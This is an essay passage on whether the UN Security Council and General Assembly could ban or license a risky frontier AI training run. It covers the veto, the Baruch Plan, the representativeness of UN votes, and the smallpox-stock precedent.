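The type of meeting affects what the Council can do. At a briefing, experts address the Council and its members respond, while in an open debate other UN members may speak too. Arria-formula meetings and interactive dialogues are informal, so they can't produce a decision.

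The South Korean president chaired the 2025 debate, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Council did not hold a meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI until September 2026, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Two months later, 85 countries spoke in the Latvian debate, according to Huế Ngày Nay's *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026). By then the focus had moved back towards war. António Guterres named military AI, disinformation and an "uncontrolled race" over the technology as the three main risks, Yeni Şafak reports.

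The Council has not adopted a resolution on AI as such or a presidential statement devoted to it. Presidential statements, which all 15 members agree on without a vote, don't bind states. According to Security Council Report, the October 2024 presidential statement was the Council's only formal text on technology as a separate subject as of 27 March 2026. Coverage of the later meetings mentions no other. In the statement, the Council promised to take scientific advances into account more systematically. UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), the official record of the meeting, shows that one speaker raised artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Efforts to follow up on the statement with analytical reports from the Secretary-General failed.

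The Council has mentioned AI in texts on other subjects. On 11 September 2026 it adopted a statement on terrorism that called for a system to counter terrorists' use of new technologies, including AI. A presidential statement had been expected, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), but The Siasat Daily's *United Nations calls for adopting AI to counter terrorists* calls it a press statement, which is less formal. Neither kind would bind states, and the text was about terrorists rather than AI companies.

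The Council's record on cybersecurity suggests that members would find it difficult to agree on even a mild text on frontier AI. In 2021 Estonia drafted a presidential statement on cyber threats that mostly restated principles states had accepted elsewhere. Estonia abandoned the draft because members disagreed about how international law applies online and worried about interfering with talks in the Assembly.

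The NYU Center on International Cooperation sees more value in the debates. It argues that when states repeat ideas such as "meaningful human control" over weapons, they gradually help form customary law. That may be true of military AI, where governments are describing their own conduct. It is less likely to be true of training runs, because few speakers have proposed a definite rule and the states with frontier companies haven't acted as if one existed.

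In autumn 2026 Latvia and Greece created an informal expert group on emerging threats, which may give Council members better advice. But Latvia's ambassador said the Council does not intend to set global rules for AI and that this remains a task for the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*.

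## How the veto would shape a ban or a permission

Even if the Security Council has the legal power to ban or license the Californian company's run, the United States and China could each veto the resolution. The effect of a veto on the run depends heavily on whether the run is allowed by default.

### Nine votes and no permanent member against

Article 27 of the Charter requires nine Council votes on matters of substance, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The literal wording requires all five to vote in favour, but the Council has long allowed resolutions to pass when permanent members abstain. In January 2020 it renewed its authorization of aid deliveries into Syria with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining. The United States could therefore let a ban on training runs pass by abstaining. Procedural decisions also need nine votes, but no member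 can veto them.

Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) cites eight occasions between 1946 and 1951 when members obeyed this rule, and finds that they have very rarely done so since 1960. Strict obedience would do little to prevent a veto of a binding ban, because the ban would belong under Chapter VII and the duty to abstain does not cover enforcement measures under that chapter. If the ban's supporters redrafted it as a proposal for peaceful settlement, the United States might have to abstain, but the resolution would normally be advisory.

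### Two default rules and two vetoes

Suppose the United States wants the 3 percent run to go ahead and China wants to stop it. These positions are invented and could easily be reversed, since both countries have frontier developers. Today the run is allowed unless somebody forbids it, but under the opposite default it would need the Council's permission.

| Default rule | Draft resolution | Veto | Invented vote (for, against, abstaining) | Result |
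|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed unless forbidden | Ban the run | United States | 13, 1, 1 | The run goes ahead |
| Allowed unless forbidden | Approve the run | China | 14, 1, 0 | The run goes ahead without approval |
| Forbidden unless allowed | License the run | China | 14, 1, 0 | The run stays forbidden |
| Forbidden unless allowed | Punish the United States for an unlicensed run | United States | 13, 1, 1 | The run is illegal but goes unpunished |

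Suppose 14 members of the Security Council vote to approve a company's training run and China vetoes it. If runs are allowed by default, the veto only denies the company a UN endorsement, but if they are forbidden by default, it keeps the run illegal.

Today the American veto protects the run completely. If the run were instead forbidden unless authorized, the veto could not by itself make it lawful, but it would still shield the United States from sanctions. The Council could therefore do little against an American government willing to break the ban, though the run's illegality might matter to American courts, the company's engineers or its Dutch suppliers.

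Even without a veto, any seven members can defeat a draft by declining to vote for it, since that leaves at most eight votes in favour and a resolution needs nine. Seven governments could therefore stop a ban today. If frontier AI development instead required the Council's permission, the same rule would let seven worried governments stop a licence, which would give countries without frontier companies some real influence when they sit on the Council.

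Reversing the default would itself take a Council decision, which the United States could veto, or a treaty, which it could refuse to sign.

The opposite default, forbidding training runs unless the Council licenses them, would also invite abuse. UN membership already works this way, because a country can join only if the Council recommends it. Security Council Report counts 96 Soviet vetoes during the Cold War, 37 of them against membership applications. China vetoed Bangladesh's application in August 1972, and Bangladesh did not join until 1974. A permanent member could similarly block a licence for a fairly safe medical model to win a concession on tariffs or to let its own companies catch up. The United States and China could also agree to license each other's dangerous runs, in which case neither veto would protect people in countries without one, such as Bangladesh.

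### Bans that one state can keep in force

If a Security Council measure has no end date, the Council needs a new decision to lift it, so one permanent member can keep it in force against the wishes of the other 14 members. The American international lawyer David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993).

The Council's sanctions on Iraq show how long this can last. The Council imposed them in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and most stayed in place until May 2003. France and Russia came to favour easing them years earlier, but the United States and Britain could veto any resolution to do so.

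An open-ended ban on training runs could outlast its purpose in the same way. If new safeguards cut the risk of a run from 3 percent to almost nothing, a permanent member whose companies were behind their competitors might still veto lifting the ban. This weakens the argument that a UN body needs less authority to forbid the run than to authorize it, because that argument assumes the body can lift the ban when the evidence changes.

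The usual remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a measure on a fixed date unless the Council renews it. But any permanent member can then veto the renewal. On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara that would have wound down the UN's 35-year-old peacekeeping mission there and backed Moroccan sovereignty. A Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then got only three votes (Lederer 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). The mission's mandate was due to expire the next day, and both drafts would have kept it going longer.

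A sunset clause is much safer on a licence than on a ban. Once a licence expires, the run is forbidden again until the Council has looked at the newest evidence, whereas a ban's expiry would allow the run, perhaps just as the most reckless company is ready to start. An open-ended licence would be worse still, since the developer's government could veto its revocation after a bad test result.

The Council has once agreed in advance to let a veto restore sanctions instead of blocking them. Resolution 2231 of 2015 lifted sanctions on Iran under a nuclear deal, but if a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and in their view the sanctions returned a month later.

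Russia and China dispute this. In September 2026 they vetoed an American draft to extend a panel of experts monitoring the sanctions, although 11 members voted for it and two abstained (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). Britain maintains that the sanctions themselves remain in force. So Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return, but they could stop the monitoring because the panel had only a one-year term.

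An AI ban could easily fail in the same way if the rule were permanent but the inspectors needed a new mandate every year. A better design would give the rule and the inspectors the same term of several years, and let a large majority, say 11 members, end both early despite a veto. The permanent members would have to accept that arrangement when they adopted the ban.

### Why the great powers have a veto

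The strongest practical argument for the veto is that a ban can't work against a great power that refuses to enforce it on its own companies. If the other 14 members of the Security Council could outvote the United States, they could pass a resolution forbidding a training run, but the run would continue. They could then give up or try to enforce the ban against a country with thousands of nuclear weapons, and a war might kill more people than the training run would.

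The Charter's drafters had both dangers in mind. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had struggled without the United States, and the major powers would not accept a duty to act on decisions they opposed. At the founding conference in 1945, the American senator Tom Connally told delegates who disliked the veto that they could go home and say they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy of the draft.

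This is a good reason to let a great power block an attack on itself, but a much weaker one for letting it block an inspection, a reporting duty or a finding that the run is dangerous, since none of these is likely to start a war. The veto covers all three if the Council treats them as substantive.

The main objection on principle is that the veto lets a state judge its own risk-taking. The American government would have some reason to be careful, because an accident that killed everyone would kill Americans too, but they are only about 4 percent of the world's population. If a run had a 3 percent chance of killing everyone, a government that counted only its own citizens would see an expected toll of about 10 million deaths instead of 246 million. It would also expect its own economy to get a large share of the benefits, so sharing the risk would not make it a fit judge of whether to proceed.

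Permanent members also use the veto to protect their allies. Security Council Report counts 94 American vetoes up to the end of 2025 and finds that the United States has most often used them to block decisions it considered harmful to Israel. A company could therefore move its training run to an ally of a permanent member and still have some protection.

A vetoed ban might have failed anyway for practical reasons, but the veto does not give the company permission.

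### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The United States once argued that no state should have a veto over a danger of this kind. On 14 June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly had set up that January. The plan would have created an International Atomic Development Authority to own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and to license the rest.

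Under the Baruch Plan, dangerous projects would have been forbidden unless licensed. Baruch saw that this rule would be worthless if violators could block their own punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said, according to Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). States would have been free to stay out of the treaty, but those that joined could not have vetoed the penalties for breaking it. Baruch wasn't trying to abolish the veto in general.

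The American plan's order of events favoured the United States, the only country with atomic bombs. It would stop making them and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, starting with an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as Smith (1946) reported in a telegram to Washington. On 24 July he rejected the American plan. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which is sympathetic to the Soviet side, stresses that the new authority would have decided by majority vote and that the United States had the majority. That was a reasonable worry in 1946. In December the Commission backed the plan's main points by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

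In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution approving the Commission's work. It tested its own bomb 14 months later.

Defenders of the veto can fairly say that the Baruch Plan failed because a great power would not let others outvote it on its own security. Even in 1946, delegates were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*. But Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, were not convinced that any agreement was possible or even desirable. If so, a plan that kept the veto would probably have failed too. Critics of the veto can point out that the United States and the Soviet Union then each judged their own risk-taking, and built tens of thousands of warheads between them.

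A similar plan for AI would face a version of the Soviet objection. The United States has far more computing power than China, so China would see a freeze at current levels as a way to preserve the American lead. The objection would be milder because China is already a serious competitor in AI, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946.

### Ways round the veto

Amending the Charter would need the consent of all five permanent members, so critics of the veto have mostly tried to work around it.

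The oldest way around a veto is Uniting for Peace, which the General Assembly created in November 1950, during the Korean War. If the United States vetoed a ban that 13 Council members supported, any nine of them could send the matter to the Assembly, because the veto does not apply to procedural decisions. The Assembly could then recommend the ban by a two-thirds majority. The Council has referred matters to the Assembly this way eight times, most recently over Ukraine in February 2022.

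A recommendation can still be useful if the states that agree with it control something important. In November 2022 the Assembly recommended a register of the damage Russia had done in Ukraine, and the Council of Europe, a separate organisation, set one up six months later. The Assembly could similarly recommend that states stop exporting the machines that make advanced chips, and the Netherlands could comply even if the United States objected. Stopping those exports would slow later runs much more than the one in California, which would use chips the company already had.

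Since April 2022 the Assembly has also had to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already dealing with the matter in an emergency session. United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024) lists 20 vetoes since then, in a count updated in August 2026. Fourteen led to debates under the new rule, none of which produced a resolution. Emergency sessions took up the other six. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that the Assembly met again on 1 October over the Iran panel.

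These debates put some pressure on the state that cast the veto. It doesn't have to explain itself, but Security Council Report found in March 2026 that every permanent member whose veto led to a debate had chosen to speak. An American ambassador would find it uncomfortable to tell Bangladesh why a company's plans justified a 3 percent chance of killing Bangladeshis. However, a debate is held only if the draft reaches a vote, and governments often drop or weaken a draft because a permanent member threatens to veto it. Supporters of a ban might therefore do well to insist on a vote even if they expect a veto.

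Many states support voluntary limits on using the veto, but most of them have no veto. Security Council Report counts 107 states that support a French and Mexican call for permanent members not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 130 that support a similar code of conduct. France is the only permanent member that supports the first, and only France and Britain support the code. Neither country has cast a veto since 1989. Both pledges concern crimes such as genocide, so they would not cover an AI accident.

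A useful pledge on AI would have to come from the United States and China. For instance, they might promise not to veto inspections that applied equally to both. Neither would have much reason to promise this unless the other did, and either could still use its veto when the vote came.

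## Whether governments at the UN can speak for everyone at risk

Governments cast the votes at the UN, with or without a veto. If the Council licensed the Californian company's 3 percent run, or the Assembly recommended a ban on it, ambassadors would vote as their governments instructed. Someone in Dhaka would have a say only through whoever governs Bangladesh.

António Guterres thinks the UN has a legitimacy that nobody else has. "Others have the power, others have the money, but not the legitimacy," he told GZERO Media in 2024. At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, he said the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*.

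Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. People exposed to a grave risk are entitled to a say in whether others may run it.
2. Governments represent their people.
3. The UN combines governments fairly.
4. So a UN decision carries the say of everyone at risk.

### A voice, a vote or a veto

The principle that people at risk should have a say is easy to accept. When Guterres opened the Global Dialogue in July 2026, he complained that somebody was running an experiment on our societies "without a plan, and without consent" (United Nations in Ukraine, *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*, 2026). The principle needs some limit, since a rise in American interest rates can put Bangladeshis out of work and hardly anyone thinks they should vote on it. But a 3 percent chance of death is a much better reason to give people a say than a change in borrowing costs.

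It is harder to agree on what having a say means. It can't mean a personal veto, because any one of eight billion people could then block a project that made everyone safer. At the other extreme, it could mean only a chance to speak. Guterres told the Bridgetown summit that the most exposed countries must have a voice in shaping decisions and should not just adapt to what others decide, according to ABC Color's *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA* (2026).

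The Geneva Dialogue gave many governments that voice. It was the first AI meeting to offer "every country a seat at the table", as Guterres put it in a press release from ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency. Berliner Zeitung reports that he later said 111 of the countries there had never joined a debate on AI before, which would be about two-thirds of the 163 delegations. He probably meant debates outside the Assembly, because more than 140 states had co-sponsored China's AI resolution in 2024. Richardson, a delegate from an interfaith group, puts the number of countries present at about 100 in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 1*, which is fewer than Guterres's count of newcomers alone. The UN's count of delegations seems more reliable, but nobody has published a list of the 111.

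Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in Bridgetown that small states often can't contribute to the rules that affect them. She also agreed that her government should have an off switch for the AI models it buys, which would give it the power to refuse a model as well as a say in the rules. An off switch might protect a Barbadian bank from a rogue AI agent, but it wouldn't stop a training run in California that could kill everyone in Barbados.

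If having a say just means being heard, the argument shows only that the UN should hear from Bangladesh before it decides. Hearing from Bangladesh doesn't give anyone permission to go ahead with the 3 percent run. To authorize the run, the UN would need permission from the person in Dhaka, or from her government if it already had the power to give permission for her.

### Three in four people live under autocracy

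Under international law, whoever is in effective control of a country can usually sign treaties for it, and the treaties still bind the country after a dictator falls. This makes agreements more stable, but it does not show whether the people wanted them.

Most people could not easily remove the government that votes for them at the UN. *Democracy Report 2026* from V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates political systems, estimates that half the world's people lived in autocracies in 2005. By 2025 the share was 74 percent, or around 6 billion people, according to Democracy Without Borders. Only 7 percent lived in liberal democracies, where courts and parliaments effectively limit an elected government.

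Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion to 2.2 billion between 2016 and 2025. India, with 1.4 billion people, accounts for most of the drop. V-Dem classes India as an autocracy, but this is disputed, and its elections are competitive enough that the ruling party lost its outright majority in 2024. If India counted as a democracy, about 56 percent of the world's people would still live in autocracies, under governments that didn't win power in a fair election.

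An autocrat can still represent his people's interest in avoiding extinction fairly well, because he would die too. But he also weighs the benefits, and many of those may go to him. He might support a dangerous training run in return for cheap chips or better surveillance software. His vote is then good evidence of what he would accept in exchange for the risk, but not of what his people would accept.

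Elected governments have a better claim to speak for their people, although voters rarely, if ever, choose them mainly for their policy on training runs. People can sometimes contribute to UN discussions without going through their governments. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that civil society groups sent in the largest share of written suggestions before the Geneva meeting, and that more than half of all suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But they point out that power is unequal within countries as well as between them, and that senior officials largely set the terms of the process. The US government chose to stay outside the Dialogue or at its edges, so Americans had little official voice there.

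Even a perfectly democratic government may lack the authority to accept such a risk for its citizens. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent people on board. An elected parliament had passed the law to save lives on the ground, but the court held that the state could not use the passengers' lives in this way. That case was about deliberate killing, which is worse than exposing people to a risk. Governments accept risks for their citizens whenever they set a speed limit or license a nuclear power station. But those risks are tiny by comparison, and the people who bear them usually get some of the benefit, so they are weak grounds for concluding that a parliament may accept a 3 percent chance of death for every citizen.

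### How 193 governments add up

India has one vote in the General Assembly for its 1.438 billion people and Tuvalu has one for its 9,816, a population ratio of about 146,500 to 1 on UN estimates for 2023.

If every member of the General Assembly votes, an important recommendation needs a two-thirds majority, or 129 states. The 129 least populous members have about 703 million people, or 8.7 percent of the world's population, so in theory their governments could carry a recommendation against the governments of nearly everyone else. The 65 least populous, with 0.9 percent, could block one. World Federalist Movement – Canada's *Binding UNGA Decisions without Charter Amendment* (2017) gives almost the same figure.

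These coalitions would never form, since the 129 include Israel, Cuba, Rwanda and the Netherlands. Real majorities usually include some very populous countries. China, India and Brazil, which together have 38 percent of the world's people, all voted for the Russian draft in November 2026. But each had only one vote in the count of 79 to 57, the same as Nicaragua. The ten most populous members have about 57 percent of the people. *How democratic is the General Assembly of the United Nations?*, the UNPA Campaign's case for a world parliament, notes that they hold only 5.2 percent of the votes.

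There is still a decent case for equal votes. A country is a political community with its own laws and language, and a small one would have no protection if votes were allocated by population alone. India and China, which have 35 percent of the world's people, could then together block anything that needed a two-thirds majority. China also has its own frontier developers.

The Security Council is harder to defend. Its five permanent members have about a quarter of the world's population, and all 15 members in 2026 have about 31 percent. No country in Africa or Latin America has a permanent seat, and neither does India. In October 2025 Guterres said the Council has a "problem of legitimacy and effectiveness" because its membership no longer reflects the world, according to TRT World's *Security Council faces ‘legitimacy crisis’ over outdated structure, says UN chief Guterres* (2025). Global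 Issues' *Guterres calls for urgent reform of the Security Council* (2025) reports that Guyana's ambassador asked for permanent seats for Africa and Latin America and a rotating one for small island states. Adding seats would include the governments of more people, but if the new permanent members also got a veto, a ban on the 3 percent run would be even harder to pass.

So Guterres's claim about legitimacy fits the Assembly, which can't bind anyone, much better than it fits the Council, which can.

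### People with no seat, or a disputed one

Some people don't have even a badly counted vote.

| People | Population in 2023 | Position at the UN |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 54.1 million | The army seized power in 2021, but the old government's ambassador kept the seat for years |
| Afghanistan | 41.5 million | The Taliban took over in 2021, but diplomats of the fallen republic kept the seat for years |
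| Taiwan | 23.3 million | No seat |
| Palestine | 5.4 million | An observer, which may speak but not vote |
| Kosovo | 1.7 million | No seat |
| Western Sahara | 0.6 million | No seat, and disputed territory |

Together they come to about 127 million people, which is only 1.6 percent of the world's population but more than the population of Japan. Taiwan's absence is also a practical problem, since the island makes most of the world's advanced chips. A Council order to control those chips would depend on a government that the UN does not recognise and never consulted.

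A member state that falls two years behind on its UN dues can lose its General Assembly vote, as Venezuela has. Children make up nearly a third of humanity but can vote in almost no national elections. People not yet born have no representative. Philosophers disagree about whether extinction would wrong people who would then never exist, but if it would, they are by far the largest unrepresented group.

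### What a majority can decide for the outvoted

Even if all these faults were fixed, so that every government was elected and nobody lacked a seat, the Assembly could still vote 129 to 64 to allow the 3 percent run. The people in the 64 countries would have said no through governments that represent them, and it isn't obvious why the other 129 countries may accept the risk of death on their behalf.

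People who lose a vote in a democracy have good reasons to accept the result. They can win the next vote, and courts protect them from the worst a majority might do. These reasons don't apply well to a UN General Assembly vote on a frontier AI training run, because there won't be another vote if the run goes wrong and no court has authority over the Assembly.

A majority of governments may also represent fewer people than the vote suggests, because each government may speak for only some of its people. If the governments of the 129 least populous countries each had the support of barely half their people, a decision they backed would have the support of about 4.4 percent of humanity. A realistic coalition would do much better, but two-thirds of governments could still easily have the support of less than half the world's people. Even a world referendum in which 90 percent said yes would leave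 some 820 million people who said no. A majority can settle which side of the road everyone drives on, because people need one rule, but it is much less clear that it can waive someone else's claim not to die in an accident.

The argument from representation therefore fails to justify permitting frontier AI risk. It better supports a ban, because no one loses their claim against the risk by being outvoted on a ban. But even a ban requires some right to rule, which the argument can't fully establish.

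### Four standards of legitimacy

Most philosophers who write about international institutions don't demand that an institution have everyone's consent. They have proposed several less demanding standards.

On the oldest view, state consent, an institution is legitimate if states agreed to it and it stays within what they agreed. Guterres relied on this view when he told the Dialogue that two 2024 texts, the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, "gave us the mandate", according to a UN transcript. The Assembly and the Council easily meet this standard because every member accepted the Charter. The Panel also meets it because the Assembly created it without a vote.

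State consent is a weak standard, though. A government that doesn't represent its people can't consent on their behalf. Poor countries also often agree because staying out would be worse. For example, few newly independent states could have refused to join the UN in protest at the veto. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010) describes a growing literature which argues that state consent alone cannot fully justify the power of international institutions.

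Buchanan and Keohane offer a standard between state consent and full world democracy. Roughly, an institution has the right to rule if it meets these conditions:

- Democratic states continue to consent to it.
- It does not violate basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better.
- It keeps to its own rules and aims.
- It is open enough for outsiders to check its claims and challenge its goals.

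The Assembly does reasonably well, since it debates in public and a recommendation rarely violates anyone's rights. It is weakest on benefit, because it has asked so little of anyone in its AI resolutions. The Council does badly at following its own rules, because its members have largely ignored the duty to abstain from voting on their own disputes. A Council licence for the 3 percent run would probably fail on human rights alone. The Panel publishes its reasoning, but companies hold much of the evidence, so outsiders can't check everything. The United States also voted against the Panel's members, and it is unclear whether one democracy's refusal is enough to violate the consent condition. States could reaffirm a founding treaty every few years to show that they still agree to it, but they have never done this with the Charter.

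It would be unfair to expect full democracy of UN bodies, because there is no world electorate. Keohane later adapted the standard to places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public. He had weak states in mind, but the description also fits the world as a whole fairly well.

The American philosopher Thomas Christiano favors an association of states in which democratic governments freely agree on fair terms. He is wary of a world democracy partly because people have unequal stakes in many decisions. A country that depends on exports has more at stake in trade rules than one that doesn't, so equal votes may be unfair. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, replies that an association of states has the same problem if it gives them equal votes. He thinks the association's real advantage is that each state has some moral freedom to stay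 out.

The case for giving people an equal say is much stronger for AI than for trade, because everyone's life is at stake in the 3 percent run even though the profits would go to a few. The freedom to stay out also offers almost no protection. Bangladesh can avoid most of a trade treaty's terms by refusing to sign, but refusing to join an AI agreement would not protect it from extinction. A fair association of willing states could legitimately limit its own members' training runs, but it could not approve a risk to the countries that had stayed out.

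By Christiano's standard, the Assembly falls short because many of its members aren't democracies, and the Council falls much further short because five states secured permanent seats and vetoes for themselves in 1945. The Panel needs less justification because nobody has to obey it. Its limit of two members per nationality is at least a fair rule for choosing whom to listen to.

Representation plays almost no part in Raz's service conception, where the test is whether an authority helps people act better on their own reasons. Raz adds that the matter must be one where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for yourself. That is plainly true for an AI company that might kill everyone, but it may not be for the person in Dhaka. Like a patient who turns down surgery, she might reasonably insist on deciding for herself whether to accept a 3 percent chance of death in exchange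 for new medicines.

None of the three bodies fits Raz's test well. The Panel has the knowledge but can't issue directives. The Council can issue them and could stop a race between rivals, but its most powerful members have companies in that race. The Assembly has neither the expertise nor the binding power. Raz's test best supports an expert regulator that does not exist yet.

### Everyone else represents fewer people

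Defenders of the UN can argue that the alternatives represent fewer people. A company's board has perhaps a dozen members, and nobody at risk chose them. About 77 million Americans, just under 1 percent of the world's population, voted for the winning presidential candidate in 2024. Even an unrepresentative General Assembly majority made up of the 129 smallest states would cover nine times as many people. Critics who reject the UN as unrepresentative but leave the decision to companies in California therefore make the problem worse.

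Guterres said in Bridgetown that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He also admitted that the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, are not adequately equipped for this.

This is the best reply to everything above, and it works well for bans. If the UN doesn't decide whether to stop the 3 percent run, the company and the American government will, so it makes sense to compare the candidates and pick the least bad. Accountability matters as well as breadth, and American officials answer to courts and voters in a way that UN ambassadors don't. But when a risk affects the whole world, hearing from 193 governments gives the UN a serious advantage over a company that hears from its shareholders.

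The reply is a weak argument for letting the Assembly permit the run, because perhaps nobody is entitled to permit it. If your neighbours voted on whether a surgeon could take your kidney, the vote would be more representative than the surgeon's own decision, but he still would have no right to take it. Similarly, the Assembly could be a far better judge of the run than the company's board and still have no right to accept a 3 percent chance of death on behalf of the person in Dhaka.

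### Weighted votes, a world parliament and citizens' assemblies

One of several proposals to make the UN more representative came from the American geographer Joseph Schwartzberg, who wanted to weight the votes in the General Assembly and then make its decisions binding. Oughton explains in *Summary of Schwartzberg's Transforming the UN System* that each country's weight would be the average of its percentage shares of the world's population, the UN's budget and the UN's membership.

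With population figures for 2023 and budget shares for 2025 to 2027, the formula gives roughly these results:

| Member | Share of votes now | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.5% | 12.7% |
| United States | 0.5% | 8.9% |
| India | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| Bangladesh | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Tuvalu | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Under the formula, Bangladesh would gain a little, and India's vote would count about 37 times as much as Tuvalu's. China and the United States would gain the most, going from 1 percent of the votes together to almost 22 percent, when a third is enough to block a decision that needs two-thirds. The formula is probably fairer than the present system for most subjects, but for this one it would give much more power to the governments with the most to gain from the run. It also wouldn't help people whose government ignores them. *General Assembly Reforms to Strengthen Its Effectiveness*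 tries to address that problem by combining an updated formula with a gradual move to direct elections for Assembly members. Both changes would require amending the Charter, so any permanent member of the Security Council could block them.

A UN parliamentary assembly would be easier to start. The Global Challenges Foundation's *A Renewed World Organization for the 21st Century* (2018) proposes that the General Assembly create one by simple majority, as a subsidiary body with only an advisory role. No state could veto its creation. The assembly's members could then build support for a conference to rewrite the Charter, leading to a world organisation with one chamber for governments and another for citizens.

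Such a parliament would let opposition politicians speak, whereas ambassadors almost never represent the opposition. A Bangladeshi member could criticize the training run even if her government had traded its vote for chips. Choosing the members would be difficult. If national parliaments chose them, China's seats would go to people the Communist Party approves of. Direct elections would be better, but autocrats would have to allow them, and the 74 percent of people who live in autocracies most need another route to the UN.

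A global citizens' assembly avoids elections by choosing ordinary people at random. In 2021 the first large one, on climate change, brought together 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world and presented its conclusions at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. With 100 seats, a lottery weighted by population gives Bangladesh about two and Tuvalu almost certainly none. A sample that small also has a wide margin of error. If 60 of the 100 approved of something, the share of people worldwide who would approve after hearing the same evidence could easily be from 50 to 70 percent. An assembly of 1,000 would be more accurate but much harder to run, with dozens of languages and some members who might fear going home after criticising their rulers.

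The members of a citizens' assembly couldn't give permission for anyone else either, since nobody chose them. But they could help determine how large a chance of catastrophe people would accept in return for the benefits of AI, a question the Panel's scientists have no special right to answer. If most members, after hearing the evidence, set the limit at one in a million, the risk from the 3 percent run would be 30,000 times that limit.

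## Earlier cases of international bodies permitting or banning shared risks

Governments have made decisions about shared dangers through international bodies for decades, though nobody has settled whether they can speak for everyone at risk. They have permitted two laboratories to keep the smallpox virus and 21 contractors to explore the deep seabed for minerals. They have also tried to stop driftnet fishing, human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear weapons, with very mixed results.

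### The last samples of smallpox

The stored samples of smallpox virus are the closest precedent for a UN body permitting a catastrophic risk. Smallpox killed up to 30 percent of the people who caught it. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, confirmed in 1980 that the disease was gone. By the mid-1980s governments had moved all the known virus to two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Koltsovo, Siberia. Atlanta had about 450 samples in 1999 and Koltsovo about 120, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Refuses to Destroy Its Rare Smallpox Stocks*. Most countries had long since stopped vaccinating, so an escape could endanger people everywhere.

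The decision belongs to the World Health Assembly, where every WHO member has one vote, though it usually works by consensus. Experts advising WHO recommended destroying the smallpox virus by the end of 1993, and later by June 1995. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999) recounts that both dates passed because scientists wanted to study the virus further and WHO's executive board put off the decision. In 1996 the Assembly recommended destroying the virus on 30 June 1999, but required a further Assembly decision first. It hoped to build a broader consensus in the meantime, and at first this seemed to work. When WHO asked its 191 members for their views in 1998, 79 replied, of which 74 wanted the virus destroyed and one was against.

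The United States and Russia, the two countries known to have the smallpox virus, both opposed destroying it. In April 1999 the Clinton administration announced that the United States would keep its samples because other countries might have secret stocks. In May the World Health Assembly repeated that the virus should be destroyed, but in the same resolution authorized its "temporary retention" until 2002 at the latest.

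According to WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (1999), the Assembly named the two laboratories, limited the purpose to research such as work on better vaccines and antiviral drugs, and required WHO to approve and control that research. These terms are about as specific as an authorization can be, though the Assembly never said how large a risk of escape it would accept.

The Assembly's permission had little legal effect. No treaty prohibited keeping the virus for peaceful research, and the Assembly's call for destruction was only a recommendation. The United States would almost certainly have kept its samples if the Assembly had refused. But the Assembly did get supervision in return for its permission. Since 2007 it has required WHO to inspect both laboratories every two years. The inspectors don't always manage this. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists no inspection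 of Koltsovo between February 2019 and October 2023.

The permission has also lasted much longer than planned. In 2002, after the attacks of 11 September had raised fears of bioterrorism, the Assembly authorized a "further, temporary, retention" with no end date (World Health Assembly, *Smallpox eradication*, 2002). In 2011 the United States asked to put off destruction for five more years and got three, according to the health policy organisation KFF. In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for further research, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. The next review is planned for 2029 or sooner, and by 2029 the temporary arrangement will be 30 years old.

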